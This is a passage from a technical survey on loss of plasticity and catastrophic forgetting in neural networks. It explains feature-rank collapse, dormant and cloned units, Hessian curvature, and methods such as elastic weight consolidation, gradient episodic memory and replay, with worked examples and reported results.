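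Liu and Mou also prove that gradient descent can follow a good solution as the task slowly changes. They model each small change in the task as a slight linear transformation of the weights, so an equally good solution always exists close to the old one. This may not be true of real tasks. Blending random labels also makes the change unusually easy for the network. Halfway through, every image has the same target, an equal probability for each label, so the network is trained to give up its old answers before it has to learn new ones.

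There is also evidence that plasticity can decline without any sudden change of task. Dohare and colleagues trained very small networks on a regression problem in which a single input bit flipped at intervals. The error eventually rose with all six activation functions they tried, and with two common ones it reached that of a linear model. They then trained a simulated ant to walk on a floor with constant friction. Its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Warm-started networks also do worse, although only the amount of data changes. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found a decline in language models trained on all their languages mixed together.

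Sudden task switches make loss of plasticity much worse on some benchmarks, but it can also happen without them. Random-label benchmarks therefore probably overstate the problem for a system that follows slow changes in its surroundings. This is less reassuring for developers who fine-tune a model on one dataset and then on an unrelated one, because they make the same kind of sudden switch as the benchmarks. They could make the switch more gradual by mixing the two datasets for a while, if they still have the first.

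### Predicting plasticity before training

A developer choosing between saved versions of a network would like to know which will learn a new task best without training them all. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, propose a score for this called *optimization readiness*. It uses the gradient g of the new task's loss L at the current weights:

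readiness = (‖g‖² / L) × ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + V)

Here ‖g‖² is the squared length of the gradient and V measures how much the gradient varies between batches. The first factor is large if the gradient is large relative to the loss. The second is close to 1 if the gradient varies little between batches relative to its size, and close to zero if it varies a lot. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a smooth loss and a small enough learning rate, the share of the loss removed by one training step is on average at least a fixed multiple of the readiness.

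The readiness score was tested on small networks saved every five tasks during long sequences. Each saved network was trained on a new task to measure how much of the loss it removed in 1, 10 or 100 steps, and the score was then used to predict which network in each pair would learn better. Random guessing would be right half the time. For a single step, readiness was right for 98.7% of pairs on the slowly changing regression problem and 90.6% on permuted MNIST, compared with 69.8% and 85.8% for the effective rank of the features, a common indicator of plasticity. At 100 steps on permuted MNIST, the two measures were closer, at 89.9% for readiness and 87.3% for effective rank.

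For networks trained on scrambled digits, the score also correctly predicted one-step learning on scrambled pictures of clothing for 97.1% of pairs. But the squared length of the gradient alone reached 96.5%, so the rest of the formula added little in this test.

Readiness requires labelled examples of the new task, so it can't detect a loss of plasticity before that task is known. On the regression problem, ten examples were enough for it to outperform the other indicators, but on permuted MNIST it became less accurate when computed from only part of the data. Its short horizon is a more serious limit. It covers a hundred steps, a small fraction of the 3,000 updates used for each ImageNet task, and a network that learns quickly at first may still level off early.

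In the same experiments, the share of the loss that the networks could remove rose quickly during the first tasks and only later declined, so a fresh network may not be the most plastic one. Accuracy on permuted MNIST followed a similar pattern in Dohare and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues suggest that early tasks teach something useful for later ones, and that this benefit outweighs the loss of plasticity for a time. A short experiment could therefore miss the decline.

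## Does the collapse of feature rank cause loss of plasticity?

Networks that have lost plasticity often have features that vary in only a few directions. Effective rank measures this narrowing, and in experiments by Wang and colleagues it predicted fairly well which of two networks would learn a new task better. The narrowing might cause the loss of plasticity, or it might be a side effect of some other cause.

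### Measuring how many directions the features use

To find the effective rank, researchers run many inputs through the network and collect the features in a matrix, with one row per input and one column per hidden unit. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds a set of perpendicular directions and gives each one a singular value, which measures how strongly the features extend along it. Dividing each singular value by their total turns them into shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

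effective rank = exp(−sum over i of p_i ln p_i)

If n directions have equal shares, the effective rank is n. If one direction has everything, it is 1. For four directions:

| Shares | Entropy | Effective rank | Directions needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.28 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.2 | 3 |

The last column shows a different measure that some papers also call effective rank. It is the smallest number of directions whose singular values make up 99% of the total. In the bottom row the two measures differ by a factor of more than two, so ranks from different papers aren't directly comparable.

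A low effective rank doesn't mean that the weak features are gone. Four ReLU units that are equally strong and never active on the same input have the shares in the top row. Multiplying one unit's incoming weights by 97 and dividing its outgoing weights by 97 leaves the network's outputs unchanged but produces the shares in the bottom row.

Rank collapse changes the speed of learning. With a squared-error loss, a readout learns along each feature direction at a rate proportional to the square of that direction's singular value. It now learns about 9,400 times as fast along the strong direction as along each of the others, so a new task that depends on the weak directions could take far too long to learn. But gradient descent also trains the features, so low rank can explain a lasting loss of plasticity only if something also stops the network from rebuilding the directions it lacks.

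### From reinforcement learning to long sequences of tasks

The idea that falling rank harms learning comes from reinforcement learning. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) studied Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward of each possible action. The network's training targets come partly from an earlier copy of itself, a practice called bootstrapping. (This Kumar is not the one who compared fine-tuning with linear probing.)

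The researchers trained agents on recorded play from Atari games. After an initial period, the rank of the last hidden layer dropped steeply, until 20 to 100 of its 512 directions made up 99% of the total. The agents' scores generally fell as the rank fell. In a small grid world, where the correct values are known, the researchers fitted a linear readout from the features to those values. The fit got worse as the rank fell, and by the end the features could no longer predict the correct values.

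Two further experiments suggest that bootstrapping causes the collapse. The rank didn't collapse when the network trained on the rewards that actually followed instead of on its own estimates. It still collapsed when the researchers restarted the network from random weights for each new set of targets. A restarted network has no inherited weights, so rank collapse can happen for reasons separate from loss of plasticity.

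The link between rank and performance also depends on which runs are compared. In *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) first found that higher rank went with better scores in a narrow set of Atari runs with one algorithm and small batches. When they added other models and a wider range of training settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. They also found that rank falls to a minimum early in training, while the agent is learning simple behaviours, and that the agent then learns complex ones. The network later loses capacity and plays badly, but only in some runs. So a low rank early in training may reflect ordinary progress.

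Gulcehre and colleagues measured how well agents played one game, not how well they learned a new one. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025), Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues trained four kinds of image network on a sequence of 40 tasks, each with five new categories. As training accuracy fell, so did effective rank, and more units became inactive or near-copies of one another. The mix of these symptoms varied with the architecture.

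Lyle and colleagues varied the observations and rewards in a set of reinforcement learning problems and compared each proposed cause of plasticity loss with their measure of plasticity. Higher feature rank was correlated with more plasticity under some reward structures and less under others. The number of inactive units, the size of the weights and the rank of the weight matrices showed similar reversals.

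### Dormant units, large weights and the tangent kernel

Inactive units are the most visible of the rival explanations. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each unit by its average activity relative to its layer:

score of unit i = average |activity of unit i| / mean of these averages over the layer

A unit is τ-dormant if its score is at most τ. If four units have average activities of 2, 1, 0.95 and 0.05, the layer's mean is 1 and the last unit's score is 0.05. That unit is dormant at a threshold of 0.1 but not at zero. A ReLU unit with a score of exactly zero is dead. It outputs zero on every input tested, and because ReLU is flat there, its incoming weights get no gradient.

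Sokar and colleagues traced dormancy mainly to changing targets. In a network training on CIFAR-10 photographs with fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell. When the researchers periodically shuffled the labels, the number jumped each time. Reinforcement learning agents training on a fixed set of recorded play still accumulated dormant units, but not if their targets were also fixed. Once dormant, units mostly stayed that way, and removing them did not harm the agent's current performance.

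One experiment tested whether dormant units impair new learning by training a network with many of them to imitate a good agent. Its performance got worse, while a fresh network steadily improved. This is clear loss of plasticity, but the two networks differed in every weight, not only in their dormant units, so the dormant units may not have caused it.

Dead units leave much of the loss of plasticity unexplained. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* reports a correlation of −0.51 between final accuracy and the share of dead units, so a linear relationship accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. Runs with fewer than about 8% dead units reliably did well, and runs with more than 25% did badly. But some networks failed because their activation function was too steep for negative inputs, and the paper attributes those failures to the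 curvature of the loss instead of dead units.

Weights also tend to grow over a long sequence of tasks, which can slow learning by making each update small relative to the weights. In a network that rescales each unit's activity to a standard size, only the direction of the unit's incoming weights matters. An update of length 0.01 at right angles to a weight vector turns it by 0.57 degrees if the vector has length 1, but by only 0.057 degrees if it has length 10. Large weights can also push units into the flat parts of their activation functions. But weight size alone is a poor guide to plasticity, since Lyle and colleagues found problems in which larger weights were associated with greater plasticity.

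The tangent kernel offers a more general account. For two inputs x and x′, it is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output f with respect to the weights:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

This measures how much a small training step on x′ moves the output on x. Suppose two images have identical gradients of length 1. Then all four entries of their kernel matrix are 1, and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. Training can raise or lower both outputs together, but it can't raise one and lower the other until the gradients change. Lyle and colleagues connected loss of plasticity to kernels with few large eigenvalues. With such a kernel, many changes in the outputs get almost no gradient.

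Dead units and duplicated features both degrade the kernel, so kernel degradation can explain cases that neither explains alone. But it doesn't identify what went wrong in a particular network. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) separates several possible causes: growing weights, drift in units' summed inputs, and training targets with a large average. Such targets can make a few feature directions much stronger than the rest, which lowers the effective rank without killing any units.

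If loss of plasticity has several causes, no single symptom should appear every time. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) compared four explanations, small updates, inactive units, low feature rank and large weights, and found that none was sufficient in all its experiments. It proposed that networks lose plasticity when the loss function becomes flat in too many directions.

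### Flat directions at the start of a new task

Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, develop this idea with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue λ is the curvature in that direction, or how quickly the slope of the loss changes along it.

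A loss with one weight shows why curvature matters. If the loss is ½λ(w − w*)², where w* is the best value, its slope is λ(w − w*). A gradient step with learning rate η therefore multiplies the remaining distance to w* by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1, this is how much of the distance is left after 100 steps:

| Curvature λ | Distance remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 99% |

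In the flattest case, the weight may be far from its best value, but the slope is so small that training hardly moves it. Most of the Hessian's eigenvalues can be close to zero at the start of a new task, and Prakash and colleagues call this *spectral collapse*.

They prove a condition for learning in a simplified network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They fix the readout, and they fix in advance which units are active on each input, so the output is linear in the weights that training can change. With a squared-error loss, each step then changes the list of errors on the training examples, r, by the rule

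r ← (I − ηG) r

where I is the identity matrix and G is the matrix of tangent kernel values for those examples. Along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, K steps leave a share (1 − ηλ)^K of the initial error. The researchers call a direction fast if this share is at most some chosen γ, which requires

λ ≥ (1 − γ^(1/K)) / η

With η = 0.1, K = 100 and γ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.23. The ε-rank is the number of eigenvalues that reach this threshold. The proof shows that the final error is at least γ times the part of the initial error that lies in the slow directions. If this bound exceeds the acceptable error, the network can't learn the task in K steps.

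Strictly, then, a network can learn a task if the initial error lies in its fast directions, even if it has only a few. Having fewer makes failure more likely, but a network with many can still fail if the error lies largely outside them. The condition also depends on the training budget, since doubling the number of steps roughly halves the threshold.

For this simplified network, G has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Hessian. For classification, Prakash and colleagues also weight the kernel by the curvature of the usual cross-entropy loss. With two categories, that curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to one of them. It is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. Their derivation for classification is approximate and most accurate near a minimum, but training on a new task usually doesn't start near one.

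The simplified network lost plasticity when trained on a sequence of scrambled-digit tasks. The ε-rank of the unweighted kernel stayed roughly flat on average, as expected, because scrambling the pixels doesn't change the kernel in a very wide network of this kind. The ε-rank of the weighted kernel fell along with accuracy.

This suggests that the network was starting new tasks with overconfident answers. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to an output score never exceeds 1 in magnitude, however wrong the score is, so large wrong scores take many steps to reverse. In this network, the gradient for a hidden unit depends on the input, the fixed pattern of active units, the fixed readout and the error at the output, but not on the rank of the hidden features. Low-rank features left by earlier tasks therefore can't be the reason for the collapse here, although Prakash and colleagues attribute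 it to them.

Feature rank does affect curvature in an ordinary deep network. A common approximation treats each layer's curvature as the Kronecker product of two matrices, one describing the features that enter the layer and the other the backpropagated errors. The ranks of the two matrices multiply, so 100 feature directions and 10 error directions give 1,000 curved directions. If the features shrink to 5 directions, only 50 curved directions remain. Under this approximation, a network can lose curvature through low feature rank, but a network with varied features can still lose it if the rank of the error matrix falls.

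The researchers then measured the Hessian in full deep networks at the start of new tasks. In ordinary training on the sequence of two-category ImageNet tasks, the eigenvalues were widely spread at task 50, but most had collapsed to near zero by task 300. Tasks that began with a larger share of curved directions tended to end with higher accuracy. The same was true of the scrambled-digit tasks.

When they added categories to CIFAR-100 five at a time, the relationship was much less clear over all 20 stages, though it was clearer in the first ten. Later stages are harder, but they also consist mostly of images the network has already learned, so a flat loss at the start may mean that there is little left to learn. The number of dead units even fell over time, partly because the growing variety of images made it more likely that at least one would activate each unit.

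### Why gradient descent may not restore lost features

A low rank is harmful only if training on the next task doesn't raise it again. Joudaki and colleagues describe two situations in which training can't raise it, because every gradient step keeps the weights inside a restricted set.

The first involves frozen units. If a unit's activation function is flat on every input the network receives, as with a dead ReLU unit, its incoming weights get no gradient and do not change. The result depends on the unit staying flat on later inputs too. A new task or a change in the layers below may activate a unit that was dead on the old data, as seems to have happened when the CIFAR-100 network was given new categories.

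The second situation involves cloned units, which are active and receive gradients but can't become different from each other. Take a network with one input x and two ReLU units. Their incoming weights are a₁ and a₂, and their outgoing weights are c₁ and c₂. When both units are active, the output is c₁a₁x + c₂a₂x. With a squared-error loss and an error e, the gradients are

for a₁: e × c₁ × x, and for a₂: e × c₂ × x

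for c₁: e × a₁ × x, and for c₂: e × a₂ × x

If a₁ = a₂ and c₁ = c₂, each pair of gradients is equal. Each pair of weights is therefore still equal after the step, and the same argument applies to the next step, whatever the data. Suppose both incoming weights are 1, both outgoing weights are 0.5, the input is 1 and the target is 2. The output is 1, so the error is −1. One step with η = 0.1 gives the following weights:

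| Outgoing weights before | Incoming weights after | Outgoing weights after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.05 and 1.05 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.07 and 1.03 | 0.8 and 0.4 |

In the second row, the units have identical activity before the step but different outgoing weights, and their activity diverges after that step. Two units that represent the same feature therefore stay identical only if they also receive the same errors.

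Joudaki and colleagues prove this for networks of any depth. When neighbouring layers both contain groups of clones, the individual weights don't have to match, as long as certain sums of weights between the groups do. Picking training examples at random doesn't separate the clones, because each example affects them in the same way. Momentum and Adam don't separate them either if their stored averages start out the same for each clone. If every hidden unit belongs to a pair of clones, training can use only about a quarter of the network's weight dimensions.

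They tested the result by training a network on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes, then doubling its width by copying every unit and rescaling the weights to keep activity the same. They trained the wider network for another 500 passes and measured how much of the variation in the units' activity could be explained by the average of each group of copies. With plain gradient descent or Adam, the copies' activity stayed similar, and the wider network remained limited to what the smaller one could do.

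Small random disturbances were often enough to free the network. In fully connected networks, adding noise 1% the size of the gradient for a single step made the clones start to separate, and more noise generally separated them faster. Dropout also worked, because it switches off random units during training and so can turn off one clone while leaving the other on. Vision transformers left the restricted set but didn't move far from it. Normalisation layers can help prevent dead and duplicated units from forming, but they didn't separate clones that already existed.

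These results show that the trap exists when the copies are perfect. In the sequence of 40 tasks, the researchers counted two units as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their activity exceeded 0.95, so the copies that formed naturally were only approximate. Gradient descent can draw near-copies back together or push them apart, depending on the curvature of the loss around the restricted set. Joudaki and colleagues don't establish which happens in general, but fully connected networks escaped easily, which suggests that such sets are often unstable.

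### How learning one task could set the trap

Joudaki and colleagues argue that the compression that helps networks with their current task also makes them drift towards these traps. One example is neural collapse, in which the features of each category converge towards a point. This can improve accuracy on new images from the same task, but it leaves fewer distinct features for the next task.

To connect this to clones, they prove that if the summed inputs to a layer's units follow a joint normal distribution, a nonlinear activation function weakens any partial correlation between the units and so raises a measure of rank. It has no such effect on units that are uncorrelated or that are perfect copies or opposites of each other. So if the rank has stopped changing, the units must be in one of these states. But the result only describes how one layer transforms its input, and doesn't prove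 that training will ever produce perfect copies.

According to the same analysis, frozen units have a different origin and can result from pressure to make features more varied. A ReLU unit decorrelates its inputs more strongly if its bias is very negative, but then it is active on very few of them. In the extreme case, it is almost never active and gets almost no gradient. Pressure to compress features can produce copies, so a remedy that only raises the rank might replace copied units with frozen ones.

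### Cause or symptom?

Only experiments that change the rank can show whether rank itself matters. Kumar and colleagues changed it by penalizing the gap between the squares of the features' largest and smallest singular values. When agents learned from recorded Atari play, the penalty improved the scores of DQN, a basic Q-learning agent, in all 16 games, by a median of 74.5%. A stronger agent improved in 11 of the 16, by a median of 14.1%. When agents collected their own data, the penalty raised one agent's median score by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the penalty treats a symptom rather than the root cause.

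Gulcehre and colleagues raised the rank in other ways, such as changing the activation function or adding a training objective, but this didn't necessarily improve performance. Both studies measured skill at a single game, so they show that raising the rank sometimes helps, but not that it restores the ability to learn a new task.

Prakash and colleagues come closer to testing that. They rewarded high effective rank during training in four settings: scrambled digits, the ImageNet pairs, the growing CIFAR-100 task, and a simulated ant on a floor whose friction changes. Networks trained this way lost plasticity in all four. A penalty on the size of the weights alone preserved it in three. (The two together worked in all four, which the section on remedies takes up.)

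This counts against low rank as the sole cause, but how strongly depends on how much the reward raised the rank. If it raised the rank only slightly, its failure to preserve plasticity is weaker evidence. The researchers chose the reward's strength for the best performance, and on the ImageNet tasks the weakest of the three strengths they tried performed best. In one ImageNet run, the reward did preserve plasticity, and the Hessian also kept its wide spread of eigenvalues.

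Curvature therefore follows plasticity more closely than feature rank does, at least in these experiments. The evidence that loss of curvature causes loss of plasticity is still indirect, because methods that preserve plasticity preserve curvature but also change the weights, the features and the number of dead units. Prakash and colleagues describe their causal claim as empirical and leave open why the Hessian collapses.

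Other interventions also make it hard to isolate the effect of rank. Sokar and colleagues gave dormant units fresh incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero, which barely changes the network's output. Agents then performed better and could make more updates on the same data without their performance collapsing. The intervention targets dormant units fairly specifically, but reviving them also adds new feature directions and replaces old weights. In a slowly changing regression problem, Joudaki and colleagues switched from ordinary training to continual backpropagation after 2.5 million examples. The rank rose and the error fell, but we can't tell from this whether the higher rank reduced the error.

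Their cloning experiment changes fewer things at once, and it suggests that rank plays a smaller role. The doubled network had a low rank for its width and got no benefit from its extra units, but it could still learn as the original did. So a fall from 500 directions to 100 may do little harm if the next task needs only 50.

A sharper test would copy one network late in a long sequence of tasks and change one thing in each copy. In one copy, researchers could rescale ReLU units, which can change the effective rank without changing any output, as in the example with the factor of 97. They could revive dead units in a second copy and add a little noise to separate duplicate units in a third. They would then measure each copy's rank and curvature before training them all on the same probing task. Since rescaling also changes the curvature, they would need pairs of copies that match on one measure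 and differ on the other. If copies with equal curvature but different ranks learned equally well, low rank would be a symptom. If the copy with the higher rank consistently learned better, rank would have an effect of its own.

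## Which methods reduce forgetting?

Most methods for reducing forgetting change the loss to account for earlier tasks, by penalizing changes to important weights, penalizing changes to old outputs, or including old examples. Others block updates that would harm earlier tasks, or keep the old weights fixed and train new ones. Each method requires more memory or computation, or reduces performance on the new task.

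### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and makes the important ones harder to change. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derive it from Bayes' rule. If D_A is the old task's data and D_B the new task's, and the two are independent, then

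log p(w | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | w) + log p(w | D_A) − constant

The first term on the right is the negative of the new task's loss. The second is the logarithm of the old task's posterior, the probability of each setting of the weights given the old data. This second term contains all the information from the old data.

Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly. EWC approximates it with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on w_A, the weights after the old task, and treats the weights as independent of one another. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of this Gaussian is −½ times the sum of F_i (w_i − w_A,i)², where F_i is large if the old data pin weight i down tightly. Reversing the signs gives the loss:

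L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) × sum over weights i of F_i (w_i − w_A,i)²

The penalty strength λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. F_i is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. Its estimate is the squared slope of the log-probability of the network's answers with respect to weight i, averaged over old examples. Near a minimum of the old task's loss, F_i approximates the curvature of that loss, so it predicts how much a change in weight i will increase it.

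Suppose the best value of a weight is 0 for the old task and 1 for the new one. With λ = 1 and a new loss of ½(w − 1)², training minimises ½(w − 1)² + ½Fw², which is lowest at w = 1/(1 + F).

| Importance F | Final weight | Loss on new task | Rise in old loss | Rise without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.045 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.05 |

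In the top row, the penalty protects the old task but prevents most of the learning on the new one. Importance also adds up across tasks, so nine earlier tasks that each give the weight an importance of 1 also hold it at 0.1. *NORACL* (2026) derives the same pattern for a simplified network of fixed size, where the share of new information that EWC lets in falls as a power of the number of tasks.

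Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on digits with scrambled pixels, and the network learned new scramblings while staying accurate on old ones. A penalty that protected all weights equally left the network too little freedom to learn the second task properly. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, counting human-level play as 1 point per game. With ordinary training, the total never rose above 1 because the agents forgot each game as they learned the next. Agents with EWC learned several games but scored less than ten separate networks would have. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication with the same title, confirmed the benefit on scrambled and rotated digits but found that networks with EWC learned new tasks slightly more slowly.

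The main weakness of EWC's diagonal approximation is that it ignores how weights act together. Suppose an old output depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂, with a squared-error loss and an importance of 1 for each weight. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output unchanged, while raising both by 1 increases the old loss by 2. EWC's penalty is 1 in both cases, so it discourages some harmless changes and penalizes some damaging ones too little.

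The estimate is also valid only close to the old weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to a trained agent's weights in directions where the Fisher values predicted it would have no effect. This lowered the agent's score about as much as adding noise to all the weights in inverse proportion to their importance. They concluded that EWC underestimates how much certain weights matter.

EWC stores two extra numbers per weight, the old value and its importance, so a model with seven billion weights needs 14 billion extra numbers. Estimating the importance requires computing gradients on hundreds or thousands of old examples. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) avoid this step in *Fishers for Free?* by reusing the running average of squared gradients that Adam already computes. This worked about as well as the separate estimate in five applications. But developers who download a model often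 get neither the old data nor Adam's averages.

### Matching the old outputs

A network can change its weights a lot and still give the same answers, so Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, penalise changes in the outputs instead. Their method needs no old examples. Before training, they run the new task's images through the old network and record its old-task outputs, such as the probability that a photograph of a sparrow shows each of 1,000 ImageNet categories. They then add a readout for the new task and train the whole network on the sum of two losses, one for the new labels and one for departures from the recorded probabilities:

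old-task loss = −sum over categories i of q_i log p_i

Here q_i is the recorded probability and p_i the current one, after we take the square root of every probability and rescale each set to add up to 1. This turns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25, which gives more weight to the less likely answers.

The table shows results for a network trained on ImageNet and then on photographs of 200 bird species.

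| Method | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen features, new classifier | 57.0% | 52.5% |
| Frozen network with added units | 57.0% | 54.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 50.9% | 57.0% |
| Learning without forgetting | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| Training on both datasets | 55.3% | 56.6% |

Output matching recovered 3.8 of the 6.1 points of ImageNet accuracy that fine-tuning lost, and it learned the bird task slightly better. The fine-tuning baseline trained the new readout first, and without that step its ImageNet accuracy fell to 42.5%. Output matching takes a little longer than fine-tuning and needs one extra pass to record the outputs.

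Bird photographs still use much of what the network has learned about photographs in general, but handwritten digits don't. When Li and Hoiem used digits as the new task, ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.1% to 49.8%, while training on both datasets kept it at 57.0%. Matching the network's original outputs on digits did little to preserve its outputs on ImageNet photographs.

### Blocking harmful updates

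Gradient episodic memory (GEM), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced along with their accuracy matrix, checks each update for conflicts with the old tasks' gradients. It stores some examples of each old task and computes their gradient at every step. If the new gradient g has a non-negative inner product with each old gradient, GEM uses it unchanged. If it conflicts with one old gradient, g_old, GEM removes the conflicting part:

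g̃ = g − [(g · g_old) / (g_old · g_old)] × g_old

If g = (−0.6, 0.8) and g_old = (1, 0), their inner product is −0.6, so the projected gradient is (−0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8). To a first approximation, the step no longer changes the old loss, but it reduces the new loss by only 0.64η instead of η.

With several old tasks, GEM looks for the vector closest to g that conflicts with none of their gradients:

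minimise ½‖g̃ − g‖² subject to g̃ · g_k ≥ 0 for every old task k

The solution is g plus a non-negative multiple of each old task's gradient. Finding it therefore means solving for one unknown per old task, at most 19 in a sequence of 20 tasks, even in a network with over a million weights.

On 20 tasks of rotated digits, GEM came close to training on all the data shuffled together.

| Method | Final accuracy, one pass | Backward transfer | Final accuracy, five passes | Backward transfer |
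|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.43 | −0.40 |
| EWC | 0.55 | −0.19 | 0.61 | −0.11 |
| GEM | 0.86 | +0.05 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| All data shuffled | 0.83 | – | 0.89 | – |

In these results, EWC protected old tasks but made the network learn new ones less well. With five passes, accuracy right after training on each task averaged about 0.71 with EWC, compared with 0.81 for ordinary training and 0.91 for GEM.

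GEM needs a gradient for every old task at each step. Training on the rotated digits took 135 seconds, compared with 11 for ordinary training and 169 for EWC. GEM's accuracy also depends on how many old examples it stores. On 20 tasks from CIFAR-100, final accuracy was 48.7% with 200 stored examples and 65.4% with 5,120. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018) reduces the computation by checking a single gradient, averaged over a random sample of old examples. This check can miss damage to one task if the others improve enough to offset it.

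The guarantee holds only for small steps of plain gradient descent, because Adam's stored gradients and rescaling can bring the conflict back.

### Replaying old examples

If a developer has old examples, the simplest option is to train on them. With a share p of old data in the mixture, the loss becomes

(1 − p) × L_new + p × L_old

Replay is hard to beat because it doesn't require estimating which weights matter. EWC approximates the old loss with a fixed quadratic penalty around the old weights, while replay measures the actual loss on old data at the current weights. Old text also contains words that are missing from the new data, and without replay the output embeddings of those words would drift.

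Very little replay can be enough. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned language models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, mixing in up to 5% of pretraining data. They conclude that 1% prevents forgetting. Their fitted formula for the rise in pretraining loss is

A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

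where D is the number of new tokens, N is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants that depend on the type of text. Replay multiplies the model's size in this formula. For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74, so 1% of old data has the same effect on forgetting as a model 6.4 times larger, and it removes about three-quarters of the first term. For a set of maths problems very unlike the pretraining text, the multiplier is 92. The constant E, about 0.05 to 0.06 nats, remains however much old data the mixture contains, so "prevents" is a slight exaggeration.

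These models were trained on at most 30 million new tokens, at a thirtieth of the peak pretraining learning rate. Heavier training can need more replay. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining a 12-billion-parameter model on legal text with 10% replay, and its loss on general text still rose by 0.125.

The variety of the replayed examples also affects forgetting. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), a replay share of 10% preserved much of what a model had learned from biographies. With the same amount of replayed text, using one biography of every person reduced forgetting noticeably more than using two biographies of half the people.

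Replay requires more computation. If a share ρ of the steps goes to old data and the model still has to see all the new data, training takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, or twice as many at 50%. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can also improve performance on the new task. They gave 150-million-parameter models only 4 million tokens of maths, code or instructions. With replay of ordinary web text, the models did as well on the new task as they would have with up to 1.87 times as much of that data. Replay also raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by up to 4.5% on web navigation and by 2% on questions in Basque. It probably helps because general text slows overfitting when new data are scarce. The benefit disappeared when most of the target data had already been in pretraining.

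### Choosing what to replay, and when

A fixed mixture includes the same share of old texts whether or not the model is forgetting them. Thede and colleagues' Replay on Demand instead scores old and new texts to decide which go into each training batch. A new text's score is its current loss minus its loss under a specialist, a copy of the model already trained on the new data alone. An old text's score is its current loss minus its loss under the original model. For example, a new text with a loss of 2.4 under the current model and 2.1 under the specialist scores 0.3. An old text whose loss has risen from 1.8 to 2.2 scores 0.4, so it has priority.

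New texts fill the batches at the start, when nothing has been forgotten, and replay increases as forgetting appears. This method learned the legal text as well as training with 10% replay did, but reduced the rise in general loss from 0.125 to 0.071 and the average drop in benchmark scores from 6.7 to 4.9 points. Both used the same number of training tokens, but this method also had to train the specialist first and score twice as many texts as it trained on. Whether it takes less compute than trying several fixed replay shares depends on how many a developer would otherwise try.

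Other schedules borrow from research on human memory. *MSSR* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives each stored example a memory strength that decays over time, and decays faster if the example's loss is high. It replays the weakest examples more often and lengthens the gaps between replay sessions as training proceeds. After three tasks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 52.1% without replay, 52.8% with fixed replay and 54.5% with MSSR. Two other models gained 1.4 and 1.6 points over fixed replay. Differences this small need to be confirmed with repeated runs.

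### When the old data are missing or not enough

Replay requires old data, and most developers of language models don't publish theirs. Nemotron 3 Super's post-training data are public, so the developers of Jupiter-N replayed some of them directly (*Jupiter-N Technical Report*, 2026). Developers without access to the original data have to use a substitute or have the model generate its own replay text, which a later section covers.

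Replaying substitute data can make forgetting worse. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught a small Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and replayed another model's pretraining data. Ordinary training on this substitute caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because it was one more new dataset to learn. Penalizing the KL divergence between the original and current models' predictions for the same texts almost eliminated forgetting. This method is output matching on general text instead of the new task's examples. It takes extra computation because it needs the original model's predictions for every replayed text.

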